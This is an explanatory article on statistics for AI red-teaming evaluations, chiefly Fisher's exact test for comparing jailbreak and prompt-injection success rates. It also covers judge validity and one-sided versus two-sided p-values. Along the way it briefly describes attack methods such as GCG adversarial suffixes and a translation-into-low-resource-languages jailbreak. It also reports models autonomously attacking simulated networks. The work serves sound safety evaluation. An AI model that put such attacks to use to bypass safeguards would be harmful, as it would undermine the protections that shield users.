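# Pre-specified two-sided Fisher's exact tests for comparing attack success rates from small counts

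## What does it mean to compare two attack success rates?

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. A red team might try to talk a chatbot into giving instructions for a crime (a jailbreak), or hide a command in an email so that an AI assistant follows the email instead of its user (a prompt injection). Researchers usually summarise the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks. They then compare the rates for two models, or for one model with and without a defence. Each rate is often based on only a few successes, so a gap between two rates can come from luck alone. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that successes would be split between the two set-ups at least as unevenly as in the data if the set-ups do not really differ.

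Suppose a team attacks a model 20 times and succeeds 6 times. It switches on a defence, attacks 20 more times and succeeds once. (The numbers are invented.) Each attempt is an attack run, which the team scores as a success or a failure, and each of the two set-ups is a condition. The ASR is 30% without the defence and 5% with it. The four counts of successes and failures make up what statisticians call a 2×2 table, and the row and column totals are its margins:

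| Condition | Successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without defence | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| With defence | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 7 | 33 | 40 |

The team wants to use its results, 6 successes in 20 runs versus 1 in 20, to draw a conclusion about attacks it has not yet run. A model's replies vary from run to run, and some attacks are better than others, so each condition has an underlying success probability that 20 runs can only estimate. The null hypothesis is that this probability is the same in both conditions, i.e. that the defence changes nothing. If so, the best estimate of the shared probability is 7 in 40, or 17.5%. Twenty runs at that rate would give 6 or more successes about 12% of the time, and 1 or none about 11% of the time. Neither result is unusual by itself, but the test depends on both together.

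Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For this table, the p-value is about 0.09. The test is two-sided, so it also counts equally extreme tables in the other direction, where the defence makes attacks easier. The team rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below a cut-off called the significance level, which is usually 0.05. Because 0.09 is above 0.05, the team cannot reject the null hypothesis here.

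A team makes a type I error if it rejects the null hypothesis when the defence has no effect. A significance level of 0.05 limits the probability of that error to at most 5%. A team can also fail to reject the null hypothesis when the defence works, especially if it has too few runs. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a stated difference is real, such as a true drop from 30% to 5%, and it increases with more runs.

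### Why the counts are small

The obvious advice to run more attacks is expensive to follow when the attackers are human. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against prompt injection that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. In the human test, seven experts attacked four models for 144 hours in total, at a cost of about US$20,000. Amateurs are slow as well. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty participants in 45-minute sessions produced 82 attack attempts, about four each.

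Automation saves much of that labour, as *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) points out, but it can require a lot of computation. One common automated attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. At default settings, it needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for a single request, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025). The same paper reports that some published evaluations cut their test sets to 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, often to save resources. Even the larger sets give imprecise estimates. With 75 successes in 150 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying probability runs from 0.417 to 0.583.

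Tests of long agent runs produce even smaller counts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lets models attack simulated company networks on their own, with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at a 32-step attack, while an earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 on the same network. Fisher's test addresses whether that difference is more than luck. Longer runs also tend to be fewer. Three older models averaged 15 runs each at up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 at up to 100 million.

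However, cost does not always justify a small number of runs. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI put the average cost of a run at around $10 and the maximum below $60. At the average price, 20 extra runs cost about $200, far less than the experts in the image-rendering study cost.

Success counts can also be small because a strong defence stops most attacks, and a larger budget doesn't change that. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the ASR for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 5.4% to 0.0% across 56 combinations of task and attack goal, or from 3 successes to none. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. As models and defences improve, more comparisons will be between a few successes and one or zero.

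### What has to match first

A test on such counts is meaningful only if the two rates measure the same kind of thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many published comparisons fail this requirement before any statistical test is applied. They give the example of comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, which would make no sense however many patients were in the trial. An ASR likewise estimates an underlying probability, and they give two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that the observed rates measure those probabilities accurately.

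Their main example is a comparison published in 2023 by Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 0.89 for their new jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, against 0.31 for GCG on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. For each harmful request, the new method sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings of the model's text generator, and a scoring model picked the most promising of these 392 responses for the final verdict. GCG got one response per request. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. So a large part of the gap could come from the number of tries, and testing more requests would not fix that.

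Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models to see how much the settings mattered. With one response per request, the ASR stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the rate for "at least one success in 49 responses" rose as the settings became more random. In another check, they gave Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each. The ASR was 0.83. An earlier study had reported 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The judges were not identical, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the jailbreaks may have added little.

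The attempt budget has to be the same in both conditions, because even accurate figures can mislead when the budgets differ. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that attackers beat Claude Opus 4.8 with a probability of 5.5% within 15 attempts and Claude Opus 5 with a probability of 2.0%. With one attempt, the probabilities are 0.5% and 0.2%. Opus 5 does better on either budget, but comparing its 15-attempt figure with Opus 4.8's one-attempt figure would make its attack success rate look four times as high.

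*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal. On the open-weight model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, against 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception had one. When both had at most five, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit alone may not explain the reversal. The paper does not claim that any of its differences is statistically significant.

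The attacks have to match too. If the team in the example had used its best ideas on the undefended model and only weaker ones on the defended model, the table would show 6 against 1 even if the defence had no effect. The requests also have to be ones the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from one benchmark and found questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. They judged that compliance would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the benchmark's ten requests about political activities. A model that answers the other nine gets a higher ASR for behaviour that is borderline or plainly allowed.

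Seemingly minor implementation details can also change the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model under several reasonable configurations, which differed in details such as the chat template and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. If the two conditions being compared use different configurations, some of the difference this causes can be wrongly attributed to the defence.

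### Who decides what a success is

A judge has to score each response. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice of judge can determine the result.

The most extreme case comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tried eight attacks on three open-weight models with the same 50 harmful requests. One of the attacks translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages in which safety training may be thin, and translates the answers back into English. Over 150 combinations of model and request, it had:

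- 144 successes (96.0%) by keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase;
- 94 successes (62.7%) by a trained classifier;
- 4 successes (2.7%) by a language model with instructions to check for refusal and to rate how specific and convincing the answer was.

The attack ranked first of the eight by keyword matching and last by the model judge. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. The model judge seems far more accurate in those cases, but nobody had independently validated it for this use, so 2.7% should not be treated as the true rate.

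Borderline cases cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the 82 attempts in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, 52 were counted as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The ASR is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. With small counts, a single verdict can change the test's result. In the running example, if the judge had counted one more attack on the undefended model as successful, the comparison would be 7 against 1, with a p-value of 0.04. If the extra success had been on the defended model instead, it would be 6 against 2, with a p-value of 0.24.

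In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an ASR. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judge model, and 23 gave no definition. Some papers fall into more than one of these categories, and others relied on rating scales, classifiers or human annotators. For a fair share of these papers, a reader cannot tell what counted as a success. The search covered papers from major conferences that describe their work as red teaming, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

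### What the test leaves alone

Fisher's test takes the four counts as given. It deals with chance variation, the kind that would shrink if the team ran more attacks. A judge's systematic errors do not shrink. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success probability, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their illustration two systems are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistake. On one system it recognises 76% of successes and passes 16% of failures, and on the other the shares are 90% and 30%. The expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. With 500 runs on each system, that means roughly 230 successes against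 300, and a p-value far below 0.001 for a difference that does not exist. Collecting more data would only make the wrong answer look firmer.

Wan and colleagues found something close to this in real data. They ran GCG on Llama-2 and Llama-3 with 520 harmful requests each, had eight automated judges label the same responses, and compared the two models with Fisher's exact test. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand, using a written criterion. By the human labels, GCG succeeded 22 times on Llama-2 and 26 times on Llama-3 (p = 0.66). With OpenAI's moderation tool as the judge, the counts were 18 and 40, and the p-value was 0.03 even after correction for multiple tests. With a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, GCG succeeded more often on Llama-2, 23 times against 10, but the difference was not significant after the correction.

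One annotator's labels can be wrong, but the reason for the disagreement here is fairly clear. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator did not count, and keyword matching identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. The tool scores a response without seeing the request, and it flags refusals that mention bombs. The difference between 18 and 40 is hard to explain by chance, as Fisher's test indicated, but most of the 40 responses were refusals.

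## How does Fisher's exact test turn four counts into a two-sided p-value?

Ronald Fisher explained the reasoning behind the test with a tea-tasting experiment in his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*. The scientist Muriel Bristol claimed that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Emory University's *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* points out that one correct answer would prove little, because a guesser is right half the time. Fisher's experiment therefore uses eight cups in random order, four with the milk first and four with the tea first. The taster knows that there are four of each and has to pick out the four milk-first cups.

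There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, and a taster who is only guessing is equally likely to pick any of them. One selection contains all four right cups. Another 16 contain three, because there are four ways to choose the right cup to miss and four ways to choose the wrong cup that replaces it. By the same counting, 36 selections contain two right cups, 16 contain one and 1 contains none. A guesser therefore gets all four with probability 1/70, or 1.4%, and at least three with probability 17/70, or 24%. At a significance level of 0.05, only a perfect selection counts as evidence of skill.

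Fisher wrote that the null hypothesis (here, that the taster is guessing) is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". A pure guesser gets three or more cups right with probability 0.243, or about one time in four. Pedersen (1996), in *Fishing for Exactness*, calculates this probability but wrongly concludes that the taster has some idea of what she is doing. R Documentation's *Fisher's Exact Test for Count Data*, the manual page for the test in the statistics language R, uses the same example and correctly concludes that the data do not establish an association.

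### From teacups to attack runs

The red team's results have the same structure, with 40 attack runs in place of the eight cups. Seven runs succeeded, 6 of the 20 without the defence and 1 of the 20 with it. If the defence changes nothing, each of the 18,643,560 possible sets of 7 runs is equally likely to be the successful set.

To count the sets that give 6 against 1, choose 6 of the 20 undefended runs (38,760 ways) and 1 of the 20 defended runs (20 ways). That makes 38,760 × 20 = 775,200 sets, which is 4.2% of the total. In general, if the conditions have n₁ and n₂ runs and s successes between them, the probability that k of the successes fall in the first condition is

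P(k) = C(n₁, k) × C(n₂, s − k) / C(n₁ + n₂, s)

where C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. Pedersen writes the same probability with factorials only. For a table with successes a and c, failures b and d, and n runs in all, it is

P = (a + b)! (c + d)! (a + c)! (b + d)! / (n! a! b! c! d!)

The four margins in the top line are the same for every table in the list, so only the four counts in the bottom line vary.

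Once the margins are fixed, a single count determines the other three. If 6 of the 7 successes are undefended, there must be 14 undefended failures, 1 defended success and 19 defended failures. The team can therefore list every possible table by going from 0 to 7 undefended successes:

| Successes without defence | Successes with defence | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 77,520 | 0.0042 |
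| 1 | 6 | 775,200 | 0.0416 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,945,760 | 0.1580 |
| 3 | 4 | 5,523,300 | 0.2963 |
| 4 | 3 | 5,523,300 | 0.2963 |
| 5 | 2 | 2,945,760 | 0.1580 |
| 6 | 1 | 775,200 | 0.0416 |
| 7 | 0 | 77,520 | 0.0042 |

The p-value also has to include results more extreme than the observed one. The only table that favours the defence more is 7 against 0. Adding it to 6 against 1 gives 852,720 ways out of 18,643,560, or a one-sided p-value of 0.0457. A two-sided p-value also includes the equally lopsided tables where the defended model does worse (1 against 6 and 0 against 7). They have the same probabilities, so the total is 0.091.

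With 7 successes in all, only four two-sided p-values are possible: 0.008 for a split of 7 and 0, 0.091 for 6 and 1, 0.41 for 5 and 2, and 1 for 4 and 3. The team could have rejected the null hypothesis only if all 7 successes had been in one condition. The same calculation can be used to compare the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI used to attack its simulated network. One succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37, so the difference could easily be luck.

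### Why the unknown success rate drops out

The rules of the tea experiment fixed every margin, because the taster had to choose exactly four cups. The red team fixed only the number of attack runs, 20 in each condition. It got 7 successes in total, but might get 5 or 11 if it repeated the experiment. The calculation nevertheless considers only tables with 7.

The reason for doing so is that the null hypothesis is incomplete. It states that both conditions have the same success probability, but it does not give the value. Call the value θ. If the runs are independent, the probability of 6 successes in the first 20 runs and 1 in the other 20 is

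C(20, 6) × C(20, 1) × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³³

because 7 runs succeeded and 33 failed, whichever condition they were in. The probability of getting 7 successes in 40 runs, split in any way, is

C(40, 7) × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³³

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of a 6–1 split among experiments with 7 successes. The factors that contain θ cancel, leaving the hypergeometric formula.

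For example, if θ is 17.5%, the probability of exactly 6 and 1 successes is 0.682%, and the probability of 7 successes in total is 16.4%. If θ is 30%, these probabilities fall to 0.131% and 3.15%. In both cases, the first probability divided by the second is 4.16%. Once the total is fixed, the team doesn't need to know the true θ.

Fay and Hunsberger (2019) explain in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* that a test that does not fix the total has to calculate the p-value for every possible θ and take the largest, which is a harder computation. They also report the statistician Frank Yates's argument that fixing the total loses little information, because the total contains very little information about which condition has the higher rate. Not all statisticians accept this argument, and the disagreement affects the choice between Fisher's test and its alternatives.

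Fay and Hunsberger found at least four meanings of "exact" in the literature. They use it only for methods that keep the type I error rate at or below the significance level, so an exact test at the 0.05 level may have an error rate of 3% or 1% rather than exactly 5%.

### Two ways to count both directions

In the running example, both conditions have 20 runs, so the list of probabilities is symmetrical and it is easy to see which tables at the far end match the observed one. With unequal numbers of runs, the list is lopsided and tables at one end may have no exact counterparts at the other. Statisticians then have to define "at least as extreme", and they have done so in more than one way. Fay (2010), in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, formally defines the two most common ones.

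The Fisher-Irwin p-value treats a table as at least as extreme if it is no more probable than the observed table. It is the sum

p = Σ P(j), over every j for which P(j) ≤ P(k)

where k is the observed count. The central p-value instead takes the smaller of the two one-sided p-values and doubles it, with a maximum of 1:

p = min(1, 2 × smaller one-sided p-value)

"Two-sided Fisher's exact test" usually refers to the Fisher-Irwin version, which is the default in R and SAS. Python's SciPy library follows the same rule in its *fisher_exact* function.

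The SciPy manual has an example small enough to check by hand. One group has 6 successes in 8 and the other has 1 in 5, so there are 7 successes in total, and between 2 and 7 of them can be in the first group. The probabilities of the six possible tables, ordered by the number of successes in the first group, are 0.016, 0.163, 0.408, 0.326, 0.082 and 0.005. The observed table has a probability of 0.082, and only the tables with 2 and 7 successes in the first group are less probable. Adding these three probabilities gives a Fisher-Irwin p-value of 0.103. The probability of 6 or more successes in the first group is 0.086, and doubling it gives a central p-value of 0.172.

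The disagreement matters more when it falls across the 0.05 line. Suppose that a team can afford only 10 runs against one model but has 100 runs against another, and it records 2 successes on each. The ASRs are 20% and 2%. With 4 successes in total, the number that fall in the 10-run condition has these probabilities under the null hypothesis:

| Successes in the 10-run condition | Successes in the 100-run condition | Probability |
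|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.6792 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2801 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0386 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.00004 |

Only the tables with 3 and 4 are less probable than the observed one, and both lie in the same direction. The opposite end contributes nothing, because its most extreme result, no successes in 10 runs, is also the most probable result. The Fisher-Irwin p-value therefore equals the one-sided p-value, 0.041, and the central p-value is 0.081. With the same data, a team that uses R's default would reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level and a team that doubles the smaller tail would not, although both would report a "two-sided Fisher's exact test".

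The central p-value is usually larger than the Fisher-Irwin p-value, but not always. Fay and Hunsberger construct a case with 8 successes in 14 against 1 in 7. The observed table has a probability of 0.072, and so does a table at the opposite end, where the second group has 5 of the 9 successes. The Fisher-Irwin rule counts this tied table, which gives a p-value of 0.159, slightly above the central value of 0.157. They also calculate a less common version by Helge Blaker, which adds the observed tail, here 0.078, to the largest opposite tail that is no more probable. The opposite tail that includes the tied table has a probability of 0.080, slightly more than the observed tail, so Blaker's method leaves the tied table out and gives a p-value of 0.087.

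| Counts | One-sided | Fisher-Irwin | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/20 against 1/20 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 6/8 against 1/5 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.172 |
| 8/14 against 1/7 | 0.078 | 0.159 | 0.157 |
| 2/10 against 2/100 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.081 |

These p-values are all calculated correctly, but they define "equally extreme" differently. Each version keeps the type I error rate within its limit. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to make the same number of runs in both conditions, because Fisher-Irwin and doubling then always give the same two-sided p-value. If that is impossible, a report should name the version it used.

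### Why the p-value and the interval can disagree

Software for Fisher's test usually prints a confidence interval for the odds ratio along with the p-value. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In the running example, they are 6/14 without the defence and 1/19 with it, so the odds ratio is (6/14)/(1/19), or about 8.1. An odds ratio of 1 means the defence makes no difference.

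If the two conditions have different success probabilities, fixing the total number of successes removes everything about them except their odds ratio, by the same cancellation that removed θ. The probability of each table is then the number of ways it can occur times the odds ratio to the power k, where k is the number of successes in the first condition, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, true success rates of 30% and 5% have an odds ratio of 8.1, which gives a 6–1 split of 7 successes a probability of 42%, ten times its probability under the null hypothesis.

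The team can therefore test any odds ratio, not just 1. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of odds ratios that the test would not reject at the 0.05 level. For 6 of 20 against 1 of 20, the central version gives an interval from 0.80 to about 394. The interval includes 1, which agrees with the p-value of 0.091. It is so wide because the team can't estimate precisely how rare successes are on the defended model from a single success.

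If the p-value is at or below 0.05, the 95% interval should exclude 1. But Fay and Hunsberger found that R and SAS by default combine the Fisher-Irwin p-value with an interval calculated by the central method, so the two can disagree. *exact2x2* (Fay, 2026), the guide to an R package that Fay wrote to fix this, gives an example with small counts. For 6 events in 18 against 12 in 17, R's standard function prints a p-value of 0.044 and an interval from 0.039 to 1.056. The p-value is significant at the 0.05 level, but the interval includes 1, the value for no difference.

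The contradiction disappears if the p-value and interval come from the same method. The Fisher-Irwin p-value of 0.044 matches an interval from 0.044 to 0.917, which excludes 1, while the printed interval matches the central p-value of 0.061. Another of Fay's examples, with 4 events in 54 against 11 in 580, looks more like a red-teaming result. R gives a p-value of 0.032, but its interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.92 to 14.58, which includes 1. Those groups differ greatly in size, but the contradiction can arise even when the sizes differ by only one, as 18 and 17 do. When both conditions have the same number of runs, the Fisher-Irwin and central p-values for an odds ratio of 1 are equal, so R's p-value and interval cannot disagree about whether there is a difference.

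However, matching the methods does not remove every contradiction. Fay and Hunsberger give the example of 7 successes in 262 against 30 in 494, or 2.7% against 6.1%. The Fisher-Irwin test narrowly rejects an odds ratio of 1 (p = 0.04996), but does not reject 0.99 (p = 0.05005) or 1.01 (p = 0.05006). The odds ratios it does not reject run from 0.177 to 0.993 and from 1.006 to 1.014. A confidence interval cannot have a gap, so it covers the whole range from 0.177 to 1.014, including 1, which the test rejects.

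This happens because changing the assumed odds ratio changes the probability of every table. A table at the far end can become slightly more probable than the observed one and drop out of the Fisher-Irwin sum. The p-value then jumps, and it can cross 0.05 more than once. The central p-value always adds up the same tail, so it has no such jumps, and it never contradicts its own interval. Fay notes that such contradictions are very rare if the p-value and interval match, but that those from mixed defaults are not. Mixed defaults are the main concern for most teams. No practical decision should depend on the difference between 0.04996 and 0.05005.

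### One-sided or two-sided?

The running example has a one-sided p-value of 0.046 and a two-sided p-value of 0.091, so the defence's effect is significant at the 0.05 level only under the one-sided test.

A one-sided test makes sense if only an improvement would change what the team does. Suppose the defence is slow and expensive, and the company will install it only if it lowers the ASR. The company will leave it out whether it has no effect or makes attacks easier, so the only false positive that would lead to a wrong decision is a useless defence that looks effective. Reserving part of the permitted 5% error rate for a finding that would not affect the decision then seems wasteful, particularly when each run takes a human expert several hours.

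The argument for a two-sided test is that a defence may make attacks easier. For example, a filter that marks suspicious text in an email could draw the model's attention to the instruction it should ignore. If the team had planned a one-sided test for improvement and then found the reverse of the running example, 1 success in 20 without the defence and 6 in 20 with it, the p-value would be 0.996. The team would have to treat this result like any other failure to find an improvement, and could not use the planned test as evidence that the defence may be harmful.

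MedCalc's *Fisher's Exact Test*, a manual page from a statistics software maker, sets two conditions for a one-sided test. The researchers must have specified the direction before they collected the data, and they must be willing to interpret a difference in the opposite direction as no difference. The manual adds that clinical research rarely meets these conditions. I would not rely much on a software manual alone, but the second condition is a good practical check. Few red teams would ignore a defence that raised the attack success rate from 5% to 30%. They would want to know why and would probably tell others who use it.

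The two positions mainly disagree about how often a useless defence may pass. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level lets it pass up to 5% of the time. A central two-sided test at the same level splits the 5% equally, so a useless defence passes at most 2.5% of the time and looks harmful at most 2.5% of the time. Fay and Hunsberger cite a proposal for clinical trials to run two one-sided tests, each at half the usual significance level, which is equivalent to the central test. By that standard, the one-sided p-value of 0.046 in the running example is not significant because it exceeds 0.025.

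The team has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before it sees the data. If it waits to see which condition did better and then runs a one-sided test in that direction at the 5% level, it has up to a 5% chance of a false positive in each direction, or up to 10% in total.

Halving the two-sided p-value that software prints does not always give the one-sided p-value. It works for the central p-value, which is a doubled one-sided p-value (unless it has reached the maximum of 1), but fails for the Fisher-Irwin p-value when the numbers of runs differ. For 2 of 10 against 2 of 100, half of the Fisher-Irwin p-value is 0.020, which would be significant even at the 0.025 level. The correct one-sided p-value is 0.041, twice as large, because the other end of the list added nothing to the two-sided sum. In SciPy's example, the halved value would be 0.051 and the correct one 0.086. The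 only guarantee is that the one-sided p-value in the observed direction is no larger than the Fisher-Irwin p-value. R and SciPy can both run a one-sided test directly, which avoids the problem.

### Three possible conclusions

Strictly speaking, a two-sided test has only two outcomes: the team rejects the hypothesis of equal success probabilities or it does not. Hardly anyone stops there. A team that finds a significant difference wants to say that the defence lowered the ASR, not merely that it changed it. Fay and Hunsberger describe this common practice as a rule with three possible decisions:

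- the data do not support a conclusion about the direction;
- the first condition has the higher success probability;
- the first condition has the lower success probability.

In the running example, the team can't conclude whether the defence raises or lowers the success probability. If all 7 successes had been on the undefended model, the p-value would have been 0.008, and the team could have concluded that the defence lowers it. The team could have concluded the opposite if all 7 had been on the defended model.

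If a team draws conclusions about which model is more vulnerable, it matters how the test divides its errors between the two directions. The division can be uneven, as in the comparison of 10 runs with 100. Suppose the two models are equally vulnerable and there are 4 successes in total. The Fisher-Irwin test at the 0.05 level rejects equality whenever 2 or more of the 4 fall in the 10-run condition, which happens 4.1% of the time. Each of these errors makes the model with 10 runs look more vulnerable. The opposite error cannot occur, because even 0 successes in 10 runs is not unusual. The central test rejects only when at least 3 of the 4 successes fall in the 10-run condition, which happens 0.2% of the time.

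The central test therefore gives better protection against a false claim about direction, but it misses more real differences. For example, if the 10-run model really is more vulnerable, Fisher-Irwin detects the difference from a result of 2 against 2, but the central test does not. Fay and Hunsberger recommend the central test as the default because researchers usually care about direction. They point out that power comparisons often overstate the advantage of tests like Fisher-Irwin. A fair comparison would apply the same limit on errors in each direction to both tests, which can shrink or reverse the apparent advantage.

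Doubling the smaller one-sided p-value seems the right default for attack success rates too, since it is rarely useful to know only that the defence changed something. With 20 runs in each condition, the two versions of the two-sided p-value agree, so the team can use R's standard output directly. With 10 runs in one condition and 100 in the other, it can run the one-sided test in both directions, double the smaller p-value, and report the result with the interval that R prints.

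## When is Fisher's test a better choice than a chi-squared test?

Pearson's chi-squared test is the usual alternative to Fisher's test, and the two can disagree when counts are small. For 6 successes in 20 runs against 1 in 20, the p-value is 0.037 with Pearson's test and 0.091 with Fisher's, so at the usual cut-off of 0.05 the team would reject the null hypothesis only with Pearson's. Researchers use both tests widely. *An Integer Programming-Based Approach to Construct Exact Two-Sample Binomial Tests* (Baas, Racah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of a clinical trial registry found about 2,300 analyses with Fisher's test and about 2,200 with a chi-squared test.

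### Where Pearson's p-value comes from

Pearson's test compares each count in the 2×2 table with the count that the null hypothesis predicts. The team had 7 successes in 40 runs, with half of the runs in each condition. If the defence changes nothing, the team should expect 3.5 successes and 16.5 failures in each condition. Every observed count is 2.5 away from its expected count. The test statistic is

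X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

where the sum runs over the four counts. In the example, X² = 2.5²/3.5 + 2.5²/3.5 + 2.5²/16.5 + 2.5²/16.5 = 4.33.

Converting 4.33 into a p-value requires an approximation. If the null hypothesis is true and there are many runs, X² roughly follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal (bell-curve) variable. A variable with this distribution exceeds 3.84 with probability 0.05 and 4.33 with probability 0.037.

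When there are few successes, X² can take only a handful of values, and the smooth chi-squared curve approximates them poorly. With 7 successes in total across two conditions of 20 runs each, X² is 0.17, 1.56, 4.33 or 8.48 for splits of 4–3, 5–2, 6–1 and 7–0, respectively. The curve gives a 3.7% chance of 4.33 or more. Fisher's test, which counts the possible tables, gives 9.1%.

In 1934, Frank Yates proposed a correction for this mismatch, which subtracts 0.5 from each difference before squaring it. The differences in the example shrink from 2.5 to 2, X² falls to 2.77 and the p-value rises to 0.096, close to Fisher's 0.091. The correction was useful when people did these calculations by hand, but a computer can now run Fisher's test. *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials* (Hasselblad and Lokhnygina, 2007) compared five tests and found Yates's version always inferior to Fisher's. *Alternativer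 til Fishers eksakte test*, a note in a Norwegian medical journal, also advises against the correction because it has low power and its false positive rate can exceed the significance level.

Egon Pearson, whose father Karl devised the original test, suggested a smaller change. His version multiplies X² by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of runs. This gives 4.22 in the example, with a p-value of 0.040. The factor has a simple origin. If the margins are fixed and the null hypothesis is true, the number of successes in the first condition has the variance

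n₁ × n₂ × s × (N − s) / (N² × (N − 1))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs and s is the total number of successes. That is 1.48 in the example, and 2.5²/1.48 = 4.22. Busing, Weaver and Dubois (2016), in *2 × 2 Tables*, consider the N − 1 version theoretically sounder than Karl Pearson's and its p-values more accurate. They point out that many statistics packages already include it under another name, because it equals the Mantel-Haenszel statistic for a single table.

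### Is 5 the right minimum for expected counts?

Textbooks commonly recommend Fisher's test if any expected count is below 5. The rule goes back to the statistician William Cochran, who in 1954 recommended Fisher's test for tables with fewer than 20 observations, and for tables with 20 to 40 observations if the smallest expected count was below 5. Cochran regarded the number 5 as arbitrary. The smallest expected count in the running example is 3.5, so Fisher's test is the textbook choice.

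The reasoning behind the rule is that Pearson's test produces too many false positives when expected counts are small. It's possible to check this exactly. Suppose the defence has no effect and the team makes 20 runs in each condition. Adding up the probabilities of all the tables that a test rejects at the 0.05 level gives its actual type I error rate:

| True success probability in both conditions | Expected successes per condition | Fisher | Pearson |
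|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 6 | 2.5% | 5.3% |

For this design, the rule advises against Pearson's test at the two lower success probabilities, where its error rate is well below 5%, but typically allows it at a success probability of 30%, where its error rate slightly exceeds 5%. The N − 1 version rejects the same tables here, so it has the same error rates.

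Fisher's error rate is so low because many experiments have too few successes to give a significant result. With 20 runs per condition, a significant result requires at least 5 successes in total, since even a split of 4 against 0 has a p-value of 0.106. If the true success probability is 10% in both conditions, 63% of experiments end with 4 successes or fewer, and Fisher's test cannot reject the null hypothesis in any of them. Pearson's test rejects it for 4 against 0 (p = 0.035), and that split alone contributes 2.2 percentage points of its 3.9% error rate.

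Unequal numbers of runs are a more serious problem for Pearson's test. Suppose the team makes 10 runs against one model and 100 against another, and attacks succeed 2% of the time on both. Pearson's test then gives a false positive in 8.3% of experiments, and the Fisher-Irwin test in 1.1%. Most of Pearson's false positives occur when there is one success in the 10 runs and at most one in the 100, which is enough to put its p-value below 0.05. For the earlier example of 2 successes in 10 against 2 in 100, Pearson's p-value is 0.004 and the Fisher-Irwin p-value is 0.041.

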